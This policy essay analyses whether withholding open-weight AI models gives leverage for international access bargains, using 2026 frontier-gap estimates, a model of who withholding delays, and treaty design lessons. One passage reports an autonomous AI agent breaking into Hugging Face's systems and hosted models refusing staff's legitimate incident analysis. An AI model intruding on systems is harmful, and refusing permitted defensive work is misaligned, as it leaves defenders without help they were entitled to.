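A government could instead require the developer to license the withheld model to several independent hosts, which would keep the weights secure and compete on price. This would extend Belfield's proposal to send weights to licensed companies in each country. It would preserve some competition without making the weights public, but each additional host would be another place to steal them from.

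Supply guarantees address a different abuse, in which the seller keeps the price low but refuses to serve a customer. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has held a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. An eligible member state can buy from it at market prices if its normal supply fails for non-commercial reasons. An AI agreement could similarly reserve computing capacity and a licensed copy of a model under joint control. This reserve would need regular updates because models become outdated much faster than uranium does.

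An outside body could set the capability threshold, to stop companies from setting it just above the level of their own open models. Amodei supports a body resembling the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American brokers under government supervision. Its independence would depend on who paid its staff and whether it could compel companies to cooperate. Karpf argues that outside evaluators working inside AI companies may not be independent if the industry pays them well, and may hope to be hired by the companies they evaluate if it pays them poorly. Public funding and seats for recipient countries would help.

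Such a body could judge whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but it would have no scientific basis for deciding how scarce a harmless model should be, because that depends on the terms of the bargain. A threshold set for leverage would remain a political choice, and the companies that profited from it would have a strong incentive to lobby for a low one.

Expiry dates would limit how long a mistake or successful lobbying could keep a restraint in place. Once it expired, developers could publish unless the government renewed it and justified the renewal with current evidence. But other states would expect the release and so value the bargain less. In the earlier example of a ten-year agreement, raising the cost of the obligations from 20 to 30 would raise the minimum length of restraint from two years to six.

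## How large the gap is and whom withholding delays

Withholding a model can give a provider leverage, or let a company raise its prices, only if the model is clearly better than those people can already download. How much better it is depends on the frontier gap, which is how far the best open-weight model lags behind the best closed one. Most evaluators who measured the gap in 2026 put it between four and eight months.

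### Estimates in months

The most detailed estimate covers hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026, put the leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. The easiest tasks require only some technical background, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

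UK AISI also ran each model ten times through "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such simulations.

Open models released between January and September 2025 trailed by six to ten months on UK AISI's tests, so the gap has since narrowed. But GLM-5.2 caught up only with models from February 2026 or earlier. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever recorded. The institute warns that its estimate of the gap does not predict whether open models will match these two as quickly.

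Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one measure of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

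In a separate comparison of countries, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the leading American ones closed, so this comparison also roughly measures the gap between open and closed models. The average lag was longer than in the earlier estimate at least partly because Epoch used a stricter rule, which counted a Chinese model as having caught up only if it scored no more than one point below the American one.

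The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found fairly long lags. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind leading US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model's overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

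The newest figures fall within the same range. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, was six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability (*Open-weight models*). In September, it found open models about seven months behind on a visual and spatial reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

All these estimates could be too high or too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so outsiders can't include them in comparisons. On the other hand, evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a slightly degraded version. UK AISI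 also thinks it could have got slightly better results from the open models with extra tuning. The reasons to think the gap is larger than estimated look stronger.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3, whose release set off the dispute of July 2026, was well behind the best American systems at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports its results on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn each of 41 recent security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2 with 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

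The most serious outcome on this test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 achieved it on none. In "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The simulated network has no active defenders, so even a complete run shows only that a model can attack small, poorly protected systems.

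The two institutes call their assessment preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of the way Moonshot AI hosted the model, and they switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. An ordinary customer, or a state with hosted access under a bargain, would get those models with the safeguards on. For security work, the gap between the model a state could download and the models it could use as a member may therefore be smaller than the scores suggest.

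GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap on some tests in August. It scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known security flaws, beating Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) asked how such a small model could match the leading public American ones and whether the results were real. Epoch's October estimate suggests that these results did not amount to parity. Epoch's cyber index draws on about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains.

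An open model that lags by half a year can still do harm. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build a one-click attack on the Firefox browser by working backwards from security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Why months and scores disagree

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models in June 2026 on an index published by the firm Artificial Analysis. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which closed models had first reached only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already nine points ahead at 60.

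Both figures are correct because they measure different things. The gap in months measures how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best free model, and the gap in scores measures how much better the best closed model is now. When a closed developer makes a sudden large advance, the gap in scores widens at once, but the gap in months grows by only one day per day.

The rule for calling two models equal also matters. Epoch's four-month lag corresponded to an average gap of 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, closed developers need about seven months to gain 8 points:

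*8 points ÷ 14 points a year ≈ 0.57 years ≈ 7 months*

Epoch got four months because it counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was better beyond reasonable statistical doubt. If it had required the open model to score higher, the lag would have been six months. Four, six and seven months are therefore all fair descriptions of the lag for the same models, and a treaty that referred to "models six months behind the frontier" would have to define how to measure the lag.

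The gap also varies greatly between tasks. CAISI's assessment compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview on several tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Mythos Preview (closed) | Open score as a share of closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 99% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 98% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 84% |
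| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 52% |
| Turning security flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 37% |

Both models get nearly everything right on the first two tests, so those tests no longer show a difference between them. On the last two, the closed model scores about twice as high on one and nearly three times as high on the other. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so no developer could have trained a model on its questions. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished test of this kind.

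In the earlier example, access was worth 100 and the state refused to join the bargain once its free substitute was worth 80. If a model's usefulness were proportional to its test score, GLM-5.2 would be worth 98 or 99 to a ministry that needed only answers to textbook questions, and the ministry would have no reason to accept a serious obligation. A state that wanted to modernise large amounts of old software would value it at about 52 and would join. Usefulness is not exactly proportional to test scores, and a government has many needs, but most of what ministries do with AI today, such as translating and drafting, is probably closer to the top of the table than to the bottom.

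### When a steady lag matters more

Open models could stay six months behind closed ones for years while the gap in ability kept growing. Epoch found that models built without step-by-step reasoning had improved by about 6 points a year, so a six-month lag among them meant a gap of 3 points. At 14 points a year, the same lag means a gap of 7. If progress speeds up further, the gap will be even larger for the same lag.

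Some tasks also have little value until they are finished. An attacker who reaches step 17 of 32 may not yet have reached anything worth stealing. Much legitimate work is similar. For example, a program half rewritten in a new language does not run. A small difference in general ability can therefore determine whether a model finishes the job or needs a skilled person to finish it.

Six months of exclusive use also matters more when the model is more capable. A government would gain far more from a six-month lead in finding flaws in a national power grid than it did from the same lead in drafting emails. UK AISI regards the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

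But open models also improve during those years, and a government's ordinary needs may not grow as fast. Once an open model translates well enough for a ministry, a better closed one adds little. So a constant lag can make access more valuable to states with demanding uses and less valuable to other states.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an American lead over China of about seven months and suggests that states' incentives when they sign may depend sensitively on the size of that lead. Finke is discussing limits on training, but the point also holds for access. A bargain negotiated while the best closed models were far ahead could look poor to its members a year later if that lead had shrunk.

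In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that free models had closed the gap and that governments could no longer keep AI's offensive abilities in safe hands. The K3 results a month later do not support this for the hardest attacks, where the leading American models scored more than twice as high. But the delay from withholding is short, and it may not affect the people it is meant to stop.

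### Commey's model of who waits

In July 2026 the UK and US institutes could estimate how far one model trailed another, but not how long a particular criminal group or hospital would have to wait for a comparable one. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model around that second question. A laboratory already has a model that people could use for attack or defence, and it can choose among four release policies:

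- Controlled access, through the laboratory's own servers or another gate.
- A period of access for selected defenders, followed by public release.
- Immediate release of the weights with safeguards built in.
- Immediate release with minimal restrictions.

The effect of withholding a model depends on how three groups respond. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies or organised criminal gangs, might steal the weights, distil the hosted version, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. Defenders are scattered and include the volunteers who maintain widely used software. They can also look for substitutes, but often have less money and fewer ways to get them. Opportunistic misusers will do harm with a model that is easy to get, but will not go to much trouble to find one.

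Commey assumes that under controlled access each of the first two groups finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, written λ (lambda). The probability of having one after *t* years is:

*probability of a substitute = 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>*

The average wait is 1/λ, where λ is the yearly rate. The paper's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

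Proposition 1 concerns the total time for which each group has the capability while the laboratory withholds its model. Because early access matters more than late access, Commey discounts the future at a rate ρ (rho). A group's discounted time with the capability is then:

*A = λ ÷ [ρ(λ + ρ)]*

A group's discounted years with the capability always rise with λ, the rate at which it finds substitutes. Withholding therefore gives adversaries an advantage over defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. At the paper's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90, an advantage for adversaries of 0.18 of a year, or about two months. A group that had the capability from the start would get 2.86.

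Proposition 2 concerns a single date. Releasing the model helps a group only to the extent that the group would otherwise still be without a substitute. If *q* is how useful the model is to the group, the expected capability that release adds after *t* years is:

*added capability = q × e<sup>−λt</sup>*

At the baseline rates, 61 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders have a substitute for the model after one year. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release then adds 39 per cent of the model's full capability to adversaries and 50 per cent to defenders. After two years, it adds 15 per cent and 25 per cent. The effect of release on both groups shrinks over time, but it is always larger for the group that acquires substitutes more slowly.

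Adversaries can gain more than defenders if the model is more useful for attack than for defence. After one year at these rates, defenders gain more only if the model is at least 78 per cent as useful to them as to adversaries. Commey's baseline sets the ratio at 86 per cent, so defenders gain slightly more, 0.47 against 0.43. Release would also mainly help adversaries if defenders found substitutes much faster than they did. In one of Commey's examples, with rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for adversaries, defenders gain 0.22 and adversaries 0.82.

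An incident in July 2026 shows how defenders can end up slower than attackers. An autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and the company's staff asked leading hosted models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The hosted models refused because the requests contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Commey notes that this was one case without a controlled comparison, and that it does not show how often such refusals happen. But it does show that a defender may formally have access to a model and still be unable to use it when needed.

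### Why the result does not favour release by itself

Both propositions leave out the opportunists. They have almost no other route to a substitute, so release gives them nearly the full capability. Suppose a unit of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in sophisticated adversaries' hands. After one year at the baseline rates, release then does 0.50 of good and 0.39 of harm, excluding the opportunists. If a unit does a tenth as much harm in opportunists' hands as in sophisticated adversaries', the total harm rises to 0.49 and release is still barely worthwhile. If it does a fifth as much, the total is 0.59 and the laboratory should withhold the model.

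Commey also includes a separate term for losses that result from being unable to recall the weights. The model offsets these losses with other benefits of openness, such as privacy, competition and local control. Any of these terms can outweigh the difference between 0.39 and 0.50.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 sets of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, early access for defenders in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32 per cent of cases, almost as often as safeguarded weights. It also did much better where opportunistic misuse was severe. It was best in 38 per cent of cases in the highest quarter of the severity range and under 3 per cent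 in the lowest.

For simplicity, the model assumes that the laboratory keeps to the policy it announces, that each group's rate stays constant, that the groups find substitutes independently, and that a substitute is either adequate or not. The baseline also assumes that everyone can use a released model immediately.

Kimi K3 shows how unrealistic the last assumption is. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. A large intelligence agency could do that within days of the weights' release, but a small hospital could not do it at all. Commey tests a version with delays between release and effective use. In that version, at the baseline values, immediate release with safeguards beats giving defenders early access only if defenders can use the model effectively sooner than sophisticated adversaries can.

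The assumption of independence is the most doubtful for this debate. When a Chinese developer publishes a strong model, adversaries, defenders and opportunists can all download it on the same day. If an adequate open model reliably appears about seven months after each closed one, withholding the closed model delays any group that can run the open one by at most about seven months, and after a year releasing the closed model would add almost nothing for any of them. This weakens the claim that withholding favours adversaries in the long run, but it also limits how much withholding can achieve. Commey warns against reading waiting times directly from release dates, since a model that matches another on tests may fail at the particular task a group has in mind.

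Commey also considers an adversary that already has an adequate substitute. Withholding leaves that adversary as capable as before and may deprive defenders of a useful tool, so it can be justified only by the opportunistic misuse and lasting losses it prevents. This is a better-founded version of Uren's argument because it applies to one adversary and one capability at a time.

### Applying the model to states

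Commey does not discuss access bargains, but one can extend the same reasoning to the states that a provider hopes to recruit by giving each state its own rate of finding a substitute for the model on offer. Access adds little for a state with a high rate, because that state will soon have something as good.

Suppose again that access is worth 100 a year and the obligations cost 20. The state starts without any substitute, and once it finds one, access is worth nothing more to it. Over an agreement lasting *T* years, its average gain from access is:

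*average yearly gain = 100 × (1 − e<sup>−λT</sup>) ÷ λT*

Under a ten-year agreement, a state that expects to find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year gains about 11 a year on average. That is less than it gives up by meeting its obligations, so it refuses. A state with a rate of 0.1, which expects to wait ten years for a substitute, gains about 63 and joins. The gains equal the burden of the obligations at a rate of about 0.5, so a state that expects to find a substitute within two years has no reason to sign.

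States with high rates tend to have their own data centres, engineers, AI companies and intelligence services. They are the hardest to recruit and the most able to build dangerous systems. China is the extreme case, since its developers make many of the substitutes. States with little computing power and few specialists gain most from access. A provider could recruit them fairly easily, but few of them could train a dangerous model, so their compliance reduces the risk less. Their membership would still help if it stopped developers from moving there to escape the rules.

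Even these states may not have to wait long. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. A state can also rent an open model from a commercial host. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a substitute for any model arrives within a year, almost no state should accept ten years of heavy obligations for access to that model alone.

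The provider would therefore have to give members each new generation of its models. Members would then always be roughly half a year ahead of what everyone else could download. Whether that lead is worth accepting inspections or limits on their own AI programmes depends on the gap in scores for the tasks they care about. In 2026 that gap was wide for difficult software and security work and almost nil for textbook questions.

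Withholding open models could lengthen that lead by making states slower to find substitutes, but only if it covered the models those states would use instead. GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3, the open models in the main evaluations of 2026, all came from Chinese developers, so an American promise to withhold weights would not have prevented their release.

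## Free-riding and minimum participation

A government that wants a free substitute will use the best open model it can find, whoever published it. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their weights private and Alibaba does not, the government can download Alibaba's model. A single developer outside a restraint agreement can therefore undo much of what the members achieve and make money by doing so.

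### The best model that anyone publishes

Economists classify shared benefits by how individual contributions combine. Scott Barrett's *Why cooperate?* separates goods that depend on the combined efforts of all states from weakest-link goods, which depend on the states that contribute the least. Cuts in carbon emissions are the first kind because they add up. If six countries each emit 10 units and one of them stops, the total falls from 60 to 50, whichever country it is. If three stop, it falls to 30.

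Open-release restraint is much closer to a weakest-link good, because users need only one good open model:

*lag of the best open model = smallest lag among the developers that publish*

Suppose six developers are 0, 1, 2, 5, 7 and 12 months behind the frontier, and each publishes its best model unless it has agreed not to.

| Developers that withhold | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|
| None | 0 months |
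| The first | 1 month |
| The first three | 5 months |
| The fourth alone | 0 months |
| All except the second | 1 month |
| The first five | 12 months |

Which developers sign matters more than how many sign. One group of three can achieve a lag of five months, while a different group of five achieves only one month.

The comparison with other weakest-link goods is inexact because an agreement on open models can leave out developers that are far behind, at least until everyone ahead of them has stopped publishing. Disease eradication, by contrast, has to succeed in every country, including the smallest.

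Most leading American developers already keep their best weights private, and in 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months. In the example, this corresponds to the first three developers already withholding. A formal promise from those three would guard against a change of mind, but the lag would stay at five months. Any extra leverage has to come from developers that now publish. The lag would rise to seven months if the fourth developer joined, and to 12 if the fifth did too.

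The lags could also change in response to an agreement. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, describe how Chinese developers save money by building on each other's published models. If some of them stopped publishing, the others might fall further behind. But developers elsewhere could publish replacements, and Kotasthane and colleagues call the time this would take the "compensation delay". They think a delay of 12 to 18 months would give real bargaining power to whoever withheld the models, and a delay of a few months would give almost none.

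### What a developer gains by publishing

Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had too few computers to meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. It still planned to publish the weights a week later. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, explained that publishing lets a developer use computing capacity that other companies have paid for. The model can then reach customers the developer could not serve itself.

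Moonshot can also collect money from some of those companies. The licence on the model's Hugging Face page (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3*) lets anyone download, change and resell the model. But a business that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. An organisation that uses K3 only internally does not need one. The licence gives no price, but requiring an agreement lets Moonshot ask for a share of the revenue. On 27 July, Willison (2026) found seven companies already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at the same price.

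Alibaba profits mainly through its cloud business. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models increase demand for the computing needed to train and run AI. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 34 per cent in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and its AI revenue more than doubled. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute the growth in AI revenue largely to developers who build on free Qwen models and rent Alibaba's machines to run them. Alibaba had tried offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud, as the newsletter Interconnected describes. But on 13 August 2026 it published the weights of a top-tier model for the first time, according to *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026).

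DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, gave a less commercial reason in 2024, saying that releasing open models earns a company respect. Among the American developers, Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Amazon rents out computers containing those chips. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to give away a product that its rivals have to sell.

Analysts disagree about how much a shortage of computing power leads Chinese developers to release open models. Chan thinks American chip controls make open release more attractive to them but do not fully explain it. Kotasthane and colleagues consider the shortage a minor factor, because Chinese cloud providers have spare capacity and Alibaba, which has the most computing power in China, also publishes the most models. Each account may be right about different companies. More chips might have let Moonshot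 serve its own customers, but they would not remove Alibaba's reason to publish.

A developer just behind the leaders may gain even more from publishing once the leaders withhold their models. Suppose that by publishing, the fourth developer in the example would lose 4 in sales of hosted access. Publishing would bring in 2 if better open models were available, but 10 if its own were the best open model. It would therefore lose 2 overall by publishing while the leaders do, but gain 6 once they stop, so the leaders' restraint would give it a reason to publish and undermine that restraint.

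However, the fourth developer could also charge more for hosted access once the leaders' free models were gone. If the sales it would lose by releasing its model rose from 4 to more than 10, it would keep the model private. But it would have to worry that the fifth developer, only two months behind, might publish first.

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, described similar incentives in March 2024, before the company published its Kimi models. Yang said that publishing a leading model would very likely be irrational, and that developers who had fallen behind were more likely to publish theirs. In 2025, after Moonshot had begun publishing its models, Yang described open release as partly a way to find customers, such as a start-up that builds a legal assistant on Moonshot's model.

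### Developers that could break an agreement

At least seven well-funded developers in three countries had published models, or promised to, by December 2026:

| Developer | Country | Release practice |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Published Kimi K3 in July, with conditions for large hosts |
| Alibaba | China | Published a top-tier Qwen model in August |
| DeepSeek | China | Published the final version of V4 Pro in August |
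| Meta | United States | Published Muse Glimmer in August and planned to publish its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2 |
| Nvidia | United States | Publishes models that trail the leading Chinese ones |
| Amazon | United States | Published Ergo in December |
| Mistral | France | Published Large 4 in October |

Not every leading developer could shorten the lag between the frontier and the best open model today. Amazon's Ergo scored below Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). A promise by Amazon alone to stop releasing open models would therefore have changed little for a state that wanted the best free coding model. An open release of Meta's flagship could matter much more, because Meta might publish a model closer to the frontier than any Chinese one.

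The list is also incomplete and will change. Z.ai and MiniMax publish models in China, and the American start-up Thinking Machines released its first open model in July. Lv suggests that SpaceXAI may eventually open Grok 4.6, which is closed, because the company has opened older models.

### How a minimum-participation clause works

A minimum-participation clause delays a treaty's obligations until enough states, or particular states, have ratified it. This protects the first states to join from bearing the treaty's burdens while others stay out.

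Suppose that three governments have authority over all the developers that matter. Each government loses 4 a year by restraining its developers. The access bargain is worth 10 a year to each if all three do so, and nothing otherwise. Without a minimum participation clause, a government that goes first loses 4 a year until the other two follow. If a clause delays the obligations until all three have ratified, each government loses nothing before then and has a net gain of 6 a year afterwards. They can therefore each sign safely without knowing what the others will do.

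Experiments provide some support for minimum-participation clauses. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) describes a game in which players vote on how many members an agreement needs before it takes effect. In theory, they should choose the most efficient number and then form a group of that size. The mechanism was highly effective in the experiments. But the players only had to choose the size of the group, whereas a clause on open models would also have to specify which states must join.

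A minimum participation clause solves a problem of trust among governments that all want the agreement, but it does not win over a government that would give up more than it gains. That government will refuse to sign, and if the clause requires its signature, the agreement will not bind anyone else either. The others have to pay it to join, threaten it or proceed without it.

Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* explains how penalties can change a state's choice about whether to join an agreement. Without penalties, each state may prefer to leave the work to the others, but if members penalise outsiders, each state may prefer to join once enough others have. However, a threat works only if the members would be willing to carry it out, and large penalties often hurt the states that impose them.

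The seven developers in the table come from only three countries, so few governments would need to agree, which helps. But Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that the number of states that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, and can be as high as 200 or lower than three.

An agreement can also become worthless if negotiators weaken its terms until every important state will sign. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require them to change their behaviour substantially. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, also had a participation requirement, which Barrett thinks changed little. China and India joined because it did not require them to cut emissions, and Russia joined because it received more emission rights than it needed. Negotiators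 could similarly persuade every AI power to accept a capability threshold that no open developer expected to reach for years, but this would not make the best open model any less capable.

### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had a minimum participation requirement based partly on market share. It could take effect only if at least 11 states or regional organisations ratified it and together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986, according to a note to the treaty text published by Qanoon. It met these conditions and took effect on 1 January 1989. The protocol did not require any particular state to ratify, so a country could have blocked it alone only if it accounted for more than a third of consumption.

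The treaty also made it costly to stay out. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later to extend the ban to products containing those chemicals. Members could exempt a non-member that met the same limits and reported its data. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could delay their cuts by ten years.

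From 1990, rich members also paid poorer members' costs. They had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett. India, which had planned to expand production, joined in 1992. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* attributes India's decision to join to its shrinking export market and the promise of these payments.

The members never had to impose the trade bans. Barrett thinks the threat was credible because they had their own reasons to carry it out. Without the bans, production would have moved to non-members, which economists call leakage. The treaty also had unusual support from industry, because the companies that made the old chemicals were best placed to sell the replacements.

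Restricting open releases would create some of the same interests. Companies that sell hosted models would gain if members kept out free competitors. But developers that publish models, cloud companies that host them, and their customers would lose, so members would be more divided about enforcing a ban.

The two-thirds requirement would also work badly for open models. Members that accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals could address much of the problem even if nobody else joined. But if developers that accounted for two thirds of open model downloads stopped publishing, the best remaining model might still be as good as theirs.

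### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, will take effect 180 days after all 44 states on a required list have ratified it, as Reaching Critical Will explains. The 44 are states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. It had 179 parties by September 2026, but nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires were not among them, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel had signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed.

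Russia became the ninth holdout among the required states in 2023, when it revoked its 2000 ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, citing the United States' failure to ratify. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Some other states have also tied their decisions to the American one. A list of required states thus lets each of them block the treaty and gives each an excuse to wait for the others.

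The treaty has still achieved something. Its network of more than 300 monitoring stations detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, according to a briefing by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026). The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers have also voluntarily paused testing since the 1990s. But inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect, and any of the five could lawfully resume testing.

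### A clause for open models

A required list makes sense when one missing state would defeat the agreement's purpose, as it could with open models. But a list drawn up in 2026 might be wrong by 2028. The Montreal Protocol could use consumption figures from 1986 because the chemical industry changed slowly. An agreement on open models would do better to require states according to their developers' current abilities. Its main terms might be:

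1. Each member stops developers under its jurisdiction from publishing weights above the capability threshold.
2. This duty begins 90 days after ratification by every state that has a developer less than nine months behind the frontier.
3. A technical body measures the lags and updates the list of required states every six months until the duty begins.
4. If a required state has not ratified after two years, the other required states can vote by a two-thirds majority to begin without it.
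5. Members can change the threshold by a two-thirds majority.
6. If a non-member's developer publishes a model above the threshold, members may let their own developers publish models that are no more capable.

Suppose the first three developers in the example are in one state, the fourth and fifth in another, and the sixth in a third. The nine-month rule would require the first two states to join. Together they could keep the best open model 12 months behind, but either could block the agreement. A 13-month rule would require the third state to join too. None of the six developers would then publish above the threshold, but the third state could block the agreement even though its only developer was a year behind.

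The United States and China could each block a real version, and so could France if Mistral came within nine months of the frontier. Opponents in the US Senate might prevent ratification, as they did with the test ban. China's decision would depend on its own interests in open models. Each required state could also demand a reward for its signature, since the others would get nothing without it.

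The fourth term is meant to prevent a permanent deadlock, but it would do little good if China were the state that had not joined. The remaining members would accept binding restrictions, and the best open model would still come from China, with about the same lag as before. They would gain useful protection against a release by Meta or another American developer, but no new leverage.

Majority voting on the threshold would prevent a single member from joining and then blocking changes to it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology, decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to its control lists. As adopted in 1987, the Montreal Protocol let a two-thirds majority tighten limits for all members on chemicals it already covered, if that majority also accounted for at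 least half of total consumption.

The technical body could start work before the duty took effect, as the test-ban monitors did. It could publish how far each open model lags behind the leading models, to establish which states the agreement needed. A developer might move to a non-member state to escape the duty, so members would also need rules for companies that keep staff, investors or customers in their territory.

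### Pressure on developers that stay out

Besides the chip controls in its draft treaty, MIRI's governance team recommends banning imports of AI services from non-members and offering access to members' computing clusters as a reward for joining. MIRI argues that the treaty could work even if some countries stayed out, because their chips would wear out and they could not easily make new ones.

Chip controls could slow a holdout's next model, but they could not affect one it has already trained. They are also hard to enforce. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using more of them in Thailand. And if Chan is right, a shortage of chips makes publishing more attractive, so tighter controls could encourage a developer to publish its models even as they made those models less capable.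 Members might do better to offer chips in return for a promise not to publish.

They could also try to limit distillation. Kratsios said that Moonshot had copied abilities from Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, using a system that switched between means of access to avoid detection. Kotasthane and colleagues cite evidence that K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude, which suggests distillation but does not show how much of K3's ability came from Anthropic's model.

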